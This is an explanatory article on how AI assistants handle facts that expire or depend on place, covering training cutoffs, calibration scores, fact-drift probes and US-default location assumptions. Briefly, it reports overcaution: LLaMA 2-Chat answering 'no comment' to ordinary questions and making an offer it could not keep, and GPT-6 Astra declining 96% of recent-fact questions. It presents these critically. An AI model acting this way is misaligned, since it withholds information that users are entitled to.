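# How AI assistants should signal uncertainty about time-sensitive and local facts

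## Questions whose answers expire or depend on place

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude answer questions using a language model, a system that learned to write by training on a very large body of text. Many of the questions people ask them have answers that don't change with time or place, such as the year the Second World War ended. Others concern opening hours, prices, whether an item is in stock, or where to vote, and a correct answer to these can be wrong a few hours later or in the next town. "Is the pharmacy on Mill Street open now?" is an ordinary example, and its answer depends on four facts.

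To say whether the pharmacy on Mill Street is open now, the assistant needs to know the date and time there, which Mill Street the user means (many towns have one), the regular hours for that day of the week, and any exception that applies today, such as a public holiday or a pharmacist off sick. An error in any of these can make the answer wrong. On a bank holiday Monday, for example, an assistant that relies on the usual Monday hours will wrongly say the pharmacy is open.

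For business listings, Google gives software developers one field for a place's regular hours and another for its schedule over the next seven days, with a "special days" entry for dates that differ from the usual pattern. Its "open now" field depends on the current time as well as the listed hours. According to field descriptions in the code of Chromium, the open-source browser project, that field can be missing when Google lacks the time of day or the time zone for a place's hours.

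### Where an assistant gets its information

The oldest source is the model's training data, which contains little or nothing from after the training cutoff. An assistant that relies on this alone is answering from memory. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a product page, gives that model a training cutoff of June 2026, a release date of 1 September 2026 and a retirement date no earlier than 1 September 2027. So the newest text in its training data was about two months old at release, and will be more than a year old before Anthropic withdraws the model. The model may well remember the pharmacy's regular hours if enough web pages listed them, but its memory cannot include today's date or a notice taped to the door this morning.

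An assistant usually gets the date from its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that Claude's apps load one at the start of every conversation, partly to supply up-to-date information. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the published prompt for one Claude model, has a slot for the current date and time and states that the model's reliable knowledge ends in May 2026. It tells the model to answer as a well-informed person from May 2026 would if talking to someone from the current date. The model can then use the current time to work out whether a pharmacy is open, provided the time given is in the pharmacy's time zone. Anthropic does not apply these prompts to its API, so companies that use the API to build their own assistants have to supply the date themselves.

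An assistant needs a more current source for today's exceptions. Retrieval-augmented generation, which includes web search, fetches documents when the user asks a question and uses them to help answer it. Anthropic's *Web search tool* gives the model a date for the site's last update with each search result. This date roughly approximates the observation date, which is when a source last recorded or confirmed the fact. The two dates can differ. For example, a pharmacy may redesign its home page in November but leave the opening hours as they were in March. A search may also not reach the live internet, since OpenAI lets developers restrict its search tool to stored copies of pages.

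The assistant also needs to know which Mill Street the user means. The user can settle this by typing the name of the town. Otherwise the assistant depends on location signals, which vary a good deal in quality. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT may estimate a user's country, state or city from their IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. A VPN, which routes the connection through a computer somewhere else, can make that estimate wrong. More precise location from the user's device is off by default. If the user has switched on ChatGPT's memory of past chats, a town mentioned months ago may also affect the search. Even a perfect signal shows only where the user is, and someone in Leeds may be asking about the pharmacy near their mother's house in Norwich.

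OpenAI warns developers that a local search without a location may find no useful matches. In a 2026 post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Models are told the user is in the USA*, a developer reported that turning on web search without giving a location added a line to the model's instructions that gave the United States as the user's estimated location. A reply called this expected behavior and recommended setting the location explicitly, but the developer had by then found a setting that removed the line. Such a default does more harm than giving the model no location, because a model that already has a country has less reason to ask the user for one.

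### Time-sensitive facts, local facts and their neighbors

A fact is time-sensitive if its correct value may change between when someone records it and when someone asks for it. A fact is local if its correct value depends on where the user is or which place they mean. The European Central Bank's interest rate, an example from *How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026), is time-sensitive but not local. Which side of the road people drive on is local but hardly ever changes. A pharmacy's opening hours are both time-sensitive and local.

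Many other questions are hard for an assistant because the facts are obscure, not because they expire or depend on place. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well models judge their own answers, includes a question about the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel. A model may never have learned that word, but the word does not change. Another question is what color a kiosk on a particular street corner in Madrid was on 1 April 2026. This resembles the pharmacy question because it specifies a place and a date, but the date fixes the answer permanently, so the only difficulty is access to the information. The question would be time-sensitive if it were about the kiosk's current color.

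The staff of a pharmacy on Mill Street know whether it is open, and the fact is easy to check, but an assistant's information may be out of date or describe a pharmacy on a different Mill Street. Disputed facts and questions about the future are uncertain for other reasons. Historians disagree about who designed the first American flag, and a more recent web page will not settle the question. Nobody yet knows the answer to a question about the future, so the best available reply is a forecast.

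### Six possible replies

An assistant that receives the pharmacy question can do one of six things.

| Response | What the assistant does | Sample reply |
|---|---|---|
| Answer plainly | Gives the answer with no mark of doubt | "Yes, it's open until 6." |
| Hedge | Gives an answer with words or numbers that mark it as uncertain | "Probably. It used to close at 6 on weekdays, but my information is from May." |
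| Abstain | Declines to give an answer | "I can't tell you whether it's open." |
| Ask | Requests the missing detail | "Which town is that in?" |
| Look it up | Consults a current source, then answers | "Yes. The pharmacy's website lists today's hours as 9 to 6, and it's 4:40 there now." |
| Send the user to the source | Names the place where the user can find out | "I can't check today's hours. The pharmacy can confirm them by phone." |

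A live source is one that someone responsible for the fact keeps current, such as a shop's own page, a booking system, or an employee who answers the phone. An assistant can defer to a live source by looking the fact up there or by sending the user to it.

Replies often combine several approaches, such as a hedge and a referral. Under Anthropic's prompt for Claude Opus 5, when the topic is current news, such as who holds an office, Claude should give the latest information from before its cutoff, note that it may be outdated, and point the user to web search. The prompt is stricter about doses of over-the-counter children's medicine. If Claude cannot find the product's label, it should give no number from memory and should send the person to the label's dosing chart, a pharmacist or the child's doctor. Claude should also try to address an ambiguous question before asking for clarification.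 The best reply depends on how much harm a mistake could do and how easily the user can check the answer.

### An early test of "here" and "now"

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests whether language models repeat common misconceptions, using 817 questions in 38 categories. Four of the categories cover "indexical errors" about time, location, identity (with questions such as "Who are you?") and other matters. An indexical is a word such as "now" or "here", whose meaning depends on who uses it, when and where.

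*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) lists only 11 questions about location and 16 about time, along with replies from LLaMA-7B, a small model of that period. The model answered that the closest supermarket was 100 yards away and that the time was 12:30 p.m. These invented answers tell us little about current assistants, but the reference answers are still instructive. The correct reply to the supermarket question is that it depends on the user's location. The reference answer for Barack Obama's age is his birth year, which does not expire and lets the user work out his age.

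Lin and colleagues counted a reply as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so a model could earn a perfect truthfulness score by answering "No comment" to every question. They knew this and scored informativeness separately. *Adaptive Activation Steering* (2024) reports that LLaMA 2-Chat, a later model, answered "I have no comment" both to a question about local crime rates and to one about the time. After the researchers adjusted the model's internal activity as it wrote, it gave a better answer about the time, explaining that it had no real-time information. But in the same sentence it offered to give the current time in a particular location, which it couldn't do without that information. A user who needs a local or current fact gets nothing from "no comment" and little more from an offer the assistant cannot keep.

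### Measuring whether stated confidence is right

A hedge helps only if it expresses about the right amount of doubt. An assistant is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct.

Suppose an assistant gives today's closing time for 100 shops. For 50 supermarkets it states 90% confidence, and 40 of those answers are right. For 50 small shops it states 30% confidence, and 10 are right. If its confidence were calibrated, 45 and 15 answers would have been right. The assistant is overconfident by ten percentage points in both groups, but it still gives higher confidence to the answers that are more likely to be right.

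Expected calibration error puts a number on this. It sorts answers into groups (or "bins") by stated confidence, takes the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − share correct|

For the 100 shops this gives 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.10, where zero would be perfect. The measure depends somewhat on how one draws the groups. More seriously, because half of the 100 answers were right, an assistant that attached "50% confident" to every one would score a perfect zero, and its user would not know which shops to phone first. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the general point that constant confidence equal to overall accuracy has no calibration error but fails at discrimination,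 which is the ranking of right answers above wrong ones.

The Brier score is sensitive to both. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. At 90% confidence, a right answer scores 0.01 and a wrong one scores 0.81. On the 100 shops, the assistant with two levels of confidence scores 0.17 and the one that always says 50% scores 0.25, which reverses their order.

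Overstating or understating confidence worsens an assistant's expected score. If the assistant states a probability *p* that its answer is right, and the true chance is *q*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), where lower is better. The second term does not depend on *p*, and the first is smallest when *p* equals *q*. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

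ffrench-Constant and colleagues used the Brier score to compare 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Random guessing at a stated 25% earns 0.1875. The two best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both scored 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Five of the 15 did worse than the guessing baseline. On the unknowable questions, such as the one about the Madrid kiosk, the stronger models tended to state 25% and were in fact right more often than that, so they erred on the side of caution.

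That is encouraging for facts a model never learned. The pharmacy's hours are a different problem, because the model may have learned them from a page that was correct at the time. None of the test's four categories (spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, recall of exact words and unknowable questions) covers answers that used to be right.

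## How answers go out of date and why a model's confidence does not show it

A pharmacy may keep the same opening hours for years, while the price of its sun cream changes every few months and its stock changes by the hour. Judging whether an answer from memory is still right requires knowing how long such answers usually stay correct and how old the assistant's information is. Language models are unreliable on both points, and their confidence in an answer mostly doesn't reflect either.

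### How long answers last

Piryani and colleagues' dataset, RecencyQA, sorts 4,031 questions into twelve classes by how soon the answer will probably change, from "within an hour" to "never". For example, the name of the US president typically changes every few years, while the chemical symbol for gold never changes.

Each question has a second label, which records whether its answer changes at a steady rate. The date of an annual conference changes once a year, so its rate is steady, which RecencyQA calls "stationary". The leader of the Olympic medal table can change within hours during the Games and then stays the same until the next ones. RecencyQA has 2,910 steady questions and 1,121 unsteady ones.

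Most of the labels come from language models. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, classified each question 13 times, and its most frequent answer became the label. Three other models then voted on whether the rate was steady. If Llama's 13 answers varied, the researchers marked the question as unsteady even when the other three models voted steady, so some "unsteady" labels reflect only Llama's inconsistent answers.

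To check the labels, Piryani and colleagues asked six graduate students to classify 240 of the questions, with three students classifying each one. The students' majority choice matched the dataset's class 76% of the time and its steadiness label 78% of the time. Counting neighboring classes as matches raised the first figure only to 81%, so for about a fifth of the questions the label was at least two classes away from the students' choice. A stronger check would compare the labels with records of how often the answers have changed, rather than with another set of judgments.

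Six open models then tried to name the class from the question alone. Most of the 18 combinations of model and prompt got between 24% and 52% exactly right, though three did worse. Random guessing would get 8%. Google's Gemma 3 27B scored best when its prompt included a few worked examples, with 52% exactly right, or 79% when neighboring classes also counted. These models are well behind the current leaders, which may do better.

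The unsteady questions were harder. Gemma was given the same question with two different contexts, each of which called for a different class. With its best prompt, it was right 47% of the time for the first context and 45% for the second, but right for both only 14.8% of the time. If the two results were independent, it would have been right for both about 21% of the time. The shortfall suggests that Gemma often gave the same class for both contexts, which can be correct for only one of them.

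### From an average life to a probability

A simple model from survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last, turns an answer's average life into a probability. Suppose answers of a certain kind last *m* months on average, and the chance of a change is the same every day, however long the answer has already stood. Then the chance that an answer is still true *t* months after someone last confirmed it is

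chance still true = exp(−*t*/*m*)

About 37% of answers survive for the average life, and half have gone after roughly 0.69 of it. An assistant may also have been wrong to begin with, so

chance right now = chance right at the cutoff × exp(−*t*/*m*)

Take three answers that each had a 95% chance of being right at the training cutoff, ten months ago:

| Fact | Average life | Chance still true | Chance right now |
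|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical symbol for gold | Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| A shop's opening hours | 2 years | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| A shop's price for one product | 4 months | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The two-year and four-month lives are assumptions, and the result is sensitive to them. Using an average life of one year for the price, which is one class too long in RecencyQA's terms, would raise the model's estimated chance of being right from 0.08 to 0.41. An error of only one class can therefore still make the estimate much too high.

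For prices, economists have a way to replace the assumption with a measurement. *Retail Pricing Format and Rigidity of Regular Prices* (2023), a study of three stores and 11 product categories, starts with *f*, the share of prices that change in a given week, and converts it to an average duration in weeks:

average duration = −1 / ln(1 − *f*)

This inverts the survival model, in which the share of prices that survive a week, 1 − *f*, equals exp(−1/*m*), with *m* in weeks. The four-month life in the table corresponds to about 5.6% of prices changing each week. If 20% change each week, the average life is four and a half weeks, and a ten-month-old price is almost useless as a guide to the current one.

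The result also depends on which products go into the average. If one product's price has a 1% chance of changing each week and another's has a 20% chance, the prices last about 99 weeks and 4.5 weeks on average. After ten months, the first price has a 65% chance of being unchanged and the second has almost no chance, so the average chance is 32%. The formula gives 43% if it uses the mean of those two durations, and less than 1% if it uses the duration implied by the mean frequency of change. An assistant would do better with a separate estimate for each product, or at least for each narrow category.

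### Holidays, sales and other uneven changes

A constant rate is a poor fit for changes that come on known dates. In the example above, there is about a one-in-three chance that a shop has changed its regular hours over ten months. The chance that those hours don't apply on Christmas Day is much higher and doesn't depend on how old the information is. It makes more sense to estimate the chance that the regular hours still hold and the chance that today is not an exception separately, then multiply them. The second number is close to one on an ordinary Tuesday and may be close to zero on a public holiday.

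The chance that a head of government is still in office may fall slowly for years and then drop sharply at the next election. If a shop has summer and winter hours, its hours from last December may be a better guide to this December than its hours from July, even though July is more recent.

Sales violate another assumption, that an answer stays wrong once it has changed. Suppose a shampoo costs the same all year except for one week in every eight, when it is on sale. Its price changes twice every eight weeks, so a price lasts four weeks on average, and the formula puts the chance that a ten-month-old price is still right at about one in 50,000. But someone who remembers the regular price will be right seven weeks out of eight. For this reason, *Retail Pricing Format and Rigidity of Regular Prices* measures the price shoppers pay separately from the regular price, and also calculates how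 long prices last after removing temporary price cuts.

### How old the model's information really is

The survival model measures time from when someone last confirmed the fact. The obvious substitute for that date is the developer's published training cutoff, but it is less precise than it looks because not all developers define it the same way, and some publish more than one. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5* lists a "reliable knowledge cutoff" and a "training data cutoff" separately. Both are January 2026 for that model, but they are five months apart for the older Claude Haiku 4.5.

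*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) measured models' cutoffs by asking them 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, scoring each answer from 0 to 2, and using a statistical method to find the dates at which the scores dropped. Many models had more than one drop. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 for events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Anthropic's stated cutoff of January 2025 matches the second drop but does not reveal the first. Some of the first drop may come from caution, since the share of questions the model declined also rose, from 29% to 47%.

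Asking the model for its cutoff is a poor alternative. Grok 4 gave a date in late 2023, about a year earlier than the date its developer, xAI, had published, and the test results supported xAI's date. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave September 2021, although OpenAI's own date was July 2024 and Pęzik and colleagues found the drop in test performance at September 2023.

Those models are now at least a year old. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones on financial facts in *FinCutBench*, using 200 multiple-choice questions for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. They fitted each model's monthly accuracy with a line that starts at a high level, declines, and ends at a low level. The table gives the month when each line reaches the low level.

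| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Accuracy reaches its low level |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 |

The stated cutoff dates are fairly accurate here, though OpenAI's are a few months too early. But they mark the end of a decline in accuracy that can be long. Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy began to fall with facts from October 2025, eight months before its stated cutoff. One likely reason is that people keep writing about an event for months, so the most recent events have the fewest pages in the training data. The model's decline ended in March 2026 for market movements and in June for industry news. Few people write about the opening hours of a pharmacy on Mill Street, so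 the newest page about them in the training data could easily be years old.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) also warns that a model may have information from a few months after its stated cutoff, and it recommends the release date as a safer limit. That is sensible for testing forecasts, because the model's training data may already include the outcome. For a question about a shop, an earlier date is the safer assumption, because the model's information may be older than it seems. If the page with the shop's hours was already six months old at the cutoff, the information is now 16 months old instead of ten, and the chance that the answer is right falls from 0.63 to 0.49.

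### Why confidence stays high

A model trained on many web pages that list the same closing time tends to give that time with high confidence. It gets no new training data after its cutoff, so its confidence stays high when the shop changes its hours. A model that was perfectly calibrated at its cutoff therefore becomes overconfident about time-sensitive facts, even though the model itself hasn't changed. In the opening-hours example, its confidence would still be 95% after ten months, when only 63% of such answers were right, a calibration error of 0.32. Its expected Brier score would be 0.34, compared with 0.23 for a model with 63% confidence.

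Some models are very cautious about recent events, but they may not be as cautious about older facts that have since changed. When Li, Wan and colleagues allowed "I don't know" as an answer to questions about January to September 2026, GPT-6 Astra chose it 96% of the time and got 98% of the rest right. If anything, this was too cautious, since it got 54% right when it had to choose an option. Less capable models can be much less cautious. Google's small Gemma 3 4B declined only 13% of Pęzik and colleagues' questions about events after its last drop. Both tests ask about things that were new at the time, so a model with no information from that month has no answer to recall, whereas it may recall an old answer when asked for a shop's closing time.

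There is little published evidence on calibration for facts that change over time. According to *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026), no technical report for a major frontier model has compared confidence with correctness since the GPT-4 report of 2023, which included calibration curves. Academic studies often leave out time-sensitive facts. For instance, *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) excludes from its factuality test any claims whose truth changes over time.

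*Beyond Calibration* (2026), which included GPT-5.4, provides indirect evidence. Invented answers had the highest average confidence, at 0.84 before the model reasoned about the question and 0.76 afterwards. Unlike outdated answers, these were never true, but they show that high confidence and wrong answers often occur together.

Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, studied changes in the model rather than in the world. They trained methods for estimating confidence on early versions of a model and applied them to later versions. On questions that one version got right and another got wrong, these methods did worse than ones trained on the later versions, even when they were well calibrated across the full set of questions. A good overall score can therefore hide poor calibration on the questions where the model's correctness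 has changed. A developer who updates a model's knowledge can't assume that an old method for estimating confidence still works.

### Signs of change inside the model

A model's internal activity might show that an answer is out of date even if its stated confidence does not. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues tested this on six open models in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026). They used Wikidata, a public database that records when people took up and left many posts, to build 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts of four kinds: who heads a government, who coaches a team, who chairs an organization and who owns a company. For each model, they counted a fact as "drifted" if the recorded answer at the model's cutoff differed from the answer in April 2026.

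They then sorted the models' answers into five main categories. The examples come from Llama 2, whose cutoff they set at September 2022.

| Category | Has the fact changed since the cutoff? | Whom the model names | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-correct | No | The right holder | Carney as head of the Bank of England in 2014 |
| Anachronism | No | Someone who had left before the cutoff | Toshiba as owner of Dynabook in 2020 (it was Sharp) |
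| Stale recall | Yes | Someone who had left before the cutoff | Tuchel as coach of PSG in 2026 (it was Luis Enrique) |
| Obsolete-current | Yes | The holder at the cutoff | Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania in 2024 (it was Shapiro) |
| Confabulation | Yes | Nobody on record for that post | Bilić as coach of NK Lokomotiva in 2026 (it was Jelavić) |

Across all six models, 396 answers named the person or company that held the position at the cutoff, and 454 named an earlier holder. More than half of these outdated answers were therefore already out of date at the cutoff, which fits the evidence that a model's knowledge thins out well before that date. Another 2,139 answers about changed facts matched no recorded holder. Most of these were probably invented, though gaps in Wikidata could account for some.

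The researchers next looked for a sign of drift in the models' hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each layer as it writes. They trained a linear probe on the numbers at the first word of each answer. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Here a positive total meant that the fact had probably changed. They used 80% of the facts for training and the other 20% for testing, so that the probe could not succeed by memorizing particular facts.

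The probe could have relied on the year named in each question, since a question about 2026 is more likely to concern a changed fact than one about 2014. To prevent this, the main results use only questions about years after each model's cutoff.

The measure of success was AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen fact that has changed gets a higher score than a randomly chosen fact that hasn't. A coin flip gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The drift probe scored between 0.80 and 0.93 on the six models. Methods designed to detect uncertainty or wrong answers, including some that also read hidden states, averaged between 0.49 and 0.56, close to a coin flip.

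The comparison favored the drift probe, which was the only method trained on examples of drift. Still, it shows that the usual confidence signals contain almost no information about whether a fact has changed. One of those signals is entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible words. Flagging the fifth of answers with the highest entropy missed 55% of the stale-recall answers. In 31% of stale-recall cases, the model was more certain than it was for a typical correct answer.

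Elbadry and colleagues next tested whether drift is just a mixture of correctness and uncertainty. The weights of a linear probe define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the drift direction was almost perpendicular to the correctness and uncertainty directions. This is weak evidence, since almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions. In a better test, they removed the correctness and uncertainty directions from the hidden states and retrained the drift probe. Its AUROC changed by no more than 0.002.

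The probe can presumably predict changes that took place after the model's training because it picks up clues from before the cutoff, such as how often a team replaces its coach or when a term of office ends. To see how much of this came from the frequency of past changes alone, the researchers compared the probe with the constant-rate survival model, setting each fact's rate from its own history. On facts with at least one earlier change, the survival model reached an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.91 for the probe. On the 8% of questions about facts with no earlier change, the survival model could do no better than chance, while the probe scored 0.78. The probe also did worse on facts that rarely appear near a date in a large collection of web text (0.78) than on those that often do (0.95). Facts about many small shops probably fall into the first group.

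In another test, two models with different cutoffs answered the same questions about facts that had changed between those cutoffs. The model with the earlier cutoff got the higher drift score at least 97.5% of the time. The researchers take this as evidence that the signal reflects each model's knowledge. The result is suggestive, but each model had its own probe, and the two probes were trained on opposite labels for these facts, so some of the difference may come from the probes.

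The drift probe can help decide which answers to check. In a simulation that could look up only 20% of the questions, it caught 63% of the outdated answers, compared with 49% for the survival formula, 45% for entropy, and 29% for a similar probe for correctness. The gap in overall accuracy was smaller, at 76.5% with the drift probe and 73.0% with entropy. Every lookup in the simulation returned the right answer, which real searches don't always do. The survival formula did well for a method that needs no access to the model's internals, but it requires a dated history of past changes, which few organizations have.

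The result may not carry over to today's assistants. The six models are small, with at most 9 billion parameters, and their cutoffs run from September 2022 to June 2024. The main test covers only posts and ownership. When the researchers extended it to 18 kinds of fact and tested the probe on a kind it had not trained on, the average AUROC fell to 0.82, which is still useful. However, the 18 kinds did not include prices or opening hours. A company that rents a closed model from its developer also cannot run the probe, because doing so requires access to the model's hidden states.

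Even if a probe can read the signal, the model may not use it. Elbadry and colleagues think their models store the information without using it to produce answers, because removing a related direction from the hidden states changed none of Llama 2's answers to 300 questions and fewer than 10% of the answers from two other models. But the drift probe reads a different direction, so it is still unclear how much the drift signal itself affects the answers.

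### Telling the model today's date

An assistant whose system prompt includes the date can work out how much time has passed since its cutoff, which is *t* in the survival formula, or at least a lower limit on it. It still has to recognize that a price stays accurate for months and a chemical symbol forever, and it can't tell from the date what has changed. There is also evidence that including the date changes what a model says about the current year without changing other behavior that should depend on the year.

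van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, compared two ways of finding out which year a model treats as the present. One was to ask it. The other was to have it continue phrases such as "In 1960 there" and "In 2040 there". A model that continues with "was" is treating the year as past, and one that continues with "will" or "is" is treating it as present or future. The first year in which the present and future forms become more likely than the past forms is the year implied by the model's grammar.

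Across 13 models not yet trained as assistants, this implied year was on average within about ten months of the training cutoff. By contrast, in OLMo 2, an open model with public training data, the stated year became stable only during fine-tuning, the later stage in which a model learns to follow instructions. It then matched the most common year in the fine-tuning data.

The researchers next put a sentence giving the current year into the system prompt, trying every year from 1900 to 2250. A small version of OLMo 2 that had learned to use such prompts stated the year in the prompt 94.6% of the time. The year implied by its grammar matched the prompt only 1.7% of the time and always fell between 2019 and 2030. Fine-tuning on text with all the years shifted also moved the stated year, but the implied year reached its target in only one of eight attempts. Directly editing the model's weights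 could move either year, but not both together.

Results for newer and larger models were mixed. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters always stated the year given in the prompt. The implied year matched it about 1% of the time for the two smaller models and 53% of the time for the largest. Size may therefore help, but Google's Gemma 3 models showed no such trend, and the study did not include any of the leading commercial models.

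Most of these target years are also far more extreme than anything a real assistant has to handle. The usual gap is a matter of months, and when van Adrichem and colleagues told the small OLMo 2 model that the year was 2029, both measures matched the prompt. Verb tense is also only a proxy for what matters to users, which is whether a model's confidence in a closing time it learned in the spring falls when it is given a December date.

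## Answers that depend on where the user is

A developer can supply the date automatically because it is almost the same for every user, but the relevant place varies by user and sometimes by question. An assistant can get the place wrong in three situations. A request for "the best plumber near me" obviously leaves out the place. A question about the sales tax on a car or the voting age seems complete, but the answer depends on the jurisdiction. Even when a user asks about the fire rules in a particular county, the assistant may answer from a page about another county or the whole state.

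### Silent assumptions about the country

When a question doesn't name a place, a fluent answer for the wrong country looks just like a right one. Zhang and Choi (2021) demonstrated this early on in *SituatedQA*, using the question-answering systems of the time. They removed place names from real search questions and had crowdworkers collect the answers for different places. For example, states were last created in 1959 in the United States and in 1996 in Nigeria. The systems saw only the question, so they could answer correctly for a place only by assuming the question was about it.

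One system that retrieved Wikipedia passages correctly answered 24% of questions about the United States, 10% about India, 6% about other common locations and 3% about rare ones. Zhang and Choi concluded that such systems were heavily biased toward the United States and India. The evidence for India is thin because it rests on two correct answers out of 20. Adding the place to the question raised the system's overall accuracy from 6% to 25%, so in many cases it could find the right answer when the question named the place.

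Newer models still favor the United States. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 44 questions, such as what the emergency number is and when the tax year ends, in 12 languages. In the 11 languages other than English, the American answer was also correct locally about 26% of the time (Indonesia, for instance, has the same drinking age as the United States), but the models included it in 50% of their replies.

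Much of this excess is fairly harmless. In 17.5% of replies, the model gave a correct local answer and unnecessarily added the American one. In 6.5%, the American answer replaced the local one. In another 8.7%, the answer was valid in the United States but in only some of the countries where the language is spoken. For example, one reply in Spanish gave the emergency number as 911, which is right for Mexico but not for Spain, where it is 112.

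Models also treat the user's language as a clue to their country, which fails for immigrants and many others. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, tested seven models in English and Chinese on 60 topics in law and public services, such as unemployment insurance. When the system prompt required a single answer, 74.5% of the replies in the English test used American rules and 53.3% of those in the Chinese test used China's. Without that instruction, most replies compared several countries or described general principles. A developer who demands a single answer may therefore be pushing the model to guess the country, though asking only for direct and concise answers did not have this effect.

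Those prompts were bare topic phrases, which give a model few clues. *WildSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) used questions that people had put to chatbots. Three current models defaulted to an American perspective in 9% of their answers to questions that gave no sign of the country. The rate was probably lower because many real questions have much the same answer everywhere. Web search did not help overall, and the rate with search was 13%. The study tested only whether search lowered the rate, so the increase may be due to chance. Still, a search is unlikely to correct a wrong assumption about the country if the query doesn't name one.

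### Testing whether the answer follows the place

A model that always gives the American answer will score perfectly on questions about the United States, so a test of whether a model accounts for location has to ask the same question about different places. *MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) does this with LocalNewsQA, a benchmark of 18,700 multiple-choice questions covering 17 countries. Most of the questions name the country, but 1,700 leave it out and come with a pair of countries that have different answers. One of these questions is which department publishes the census. The answer is the Department of Census and Statistics in Sri Lanka and the Office of the Registrar General and Census Commissioner in India.

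The test pairs the same question with each of two countries in turn. The strict score requires the right answer both times. A softer score requires only that the model's ranking of the two answers shifts toward the right one for each country.

Mukherjee and colleagues used the softer score to test a training method. They trained small models from scratch on news articles, and for some of the models they put each article's web address, country and continent at the top. The table shows how often the models switched answers when the prompt supplied the country.

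| Model size | Trained without place labels | Trained with place labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 6.0% | 7.8% |
| 3 billion parameters | 21.4% | 24.1% |

The labels helped a little, and the larger size helped much more. Even the best model failed to switch answers on three-quarters of the pairs, although the prompt included the country. Mukherjee and colleagues tested no model above 3 billion parameters, so we can infer little from these rates about today's assistants, which are far larger. But the design is useful at any size. A developer could ask an assistant for the voting age with the location set to the United States and then to Austria, and check that the answer changes from 18 to 16.

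### Where ChatGPT and Gemini get the location

An assistant that searches the web can learn the user's location in two ways. The application can send a city with the question, or the search service can infer a location from the network the request comes from. *Location, Location, Generation* (Chen and Koudas, 2026) tested which of these methods ChatGPT and Google's Gemini used in October 2026.

The researchers wrote 300 questions, none of which names a place. A hundred are requests for something nearby ("best plumber near me"), a hundred have answers that depend on the place ("how much is sales tax on a car"), and a hundred are not local ("best robot vacuum"). They sent each question to ChatGPT with each of 19 declared cities, 15 of them American, and with no location. They tested each combination with and without an instruction to search the web, and sent every request twice, for a total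 of 24,000 answers.

For the network test, the researchers sent the questions to both assistants without declaring a city, using connections in Canada, New York, Los Angeles, London and Sydney. They repeated the Canadian run three days later to measure how much the results drifted. With two requests each time, this added 7,200 answers, bringing the total to 31,200.

The repeats matter because an assistant rarely cites exactly the same websites twice. Chen and Koudas measured the overlap between two answers as the number of websites they share divided by the number that appear in either. They then calculated

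localization index = overlap between identical requests − overlap between requests from different places

If two identical requests share 40% of their websites, and requests from Boise and Miami share 26%, the index is 0.14. An index of zero means location made no difference beyond the usual variation between identical requests.

| Comparison | Near me | Place-dependent | Not local |
|---|---|---|---|
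| ChatGPT, two declared US cities | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| ChatGPT, declared cities in two countries | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| ChatGPT, networks in two countries | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Gemini, networks in two countries | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.23 |

ChatGPT's answers depended on the declared city, not the network. Gemini's sources changed with the country of the network, but not between New York and Los Angeles, and declared coordinates had no effect on it in a pilot test. When asked which store has the cheapest groceries, Gemini recommended Aldi, Lidl and Tesco on a British network and No Frills, Walmart and Food Basics on a Canadian one.

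When ChatGPT had no declared location, it sensibly asked for a ZIP code or city in response to 63% of the near-me questions. With a location, it asked only 4% of the time. When it searched without a location, its sources resembled those for American cities much more than those for other countries. This fits a developer's earlier observation that OpenAI's search tool defaults to the United States.

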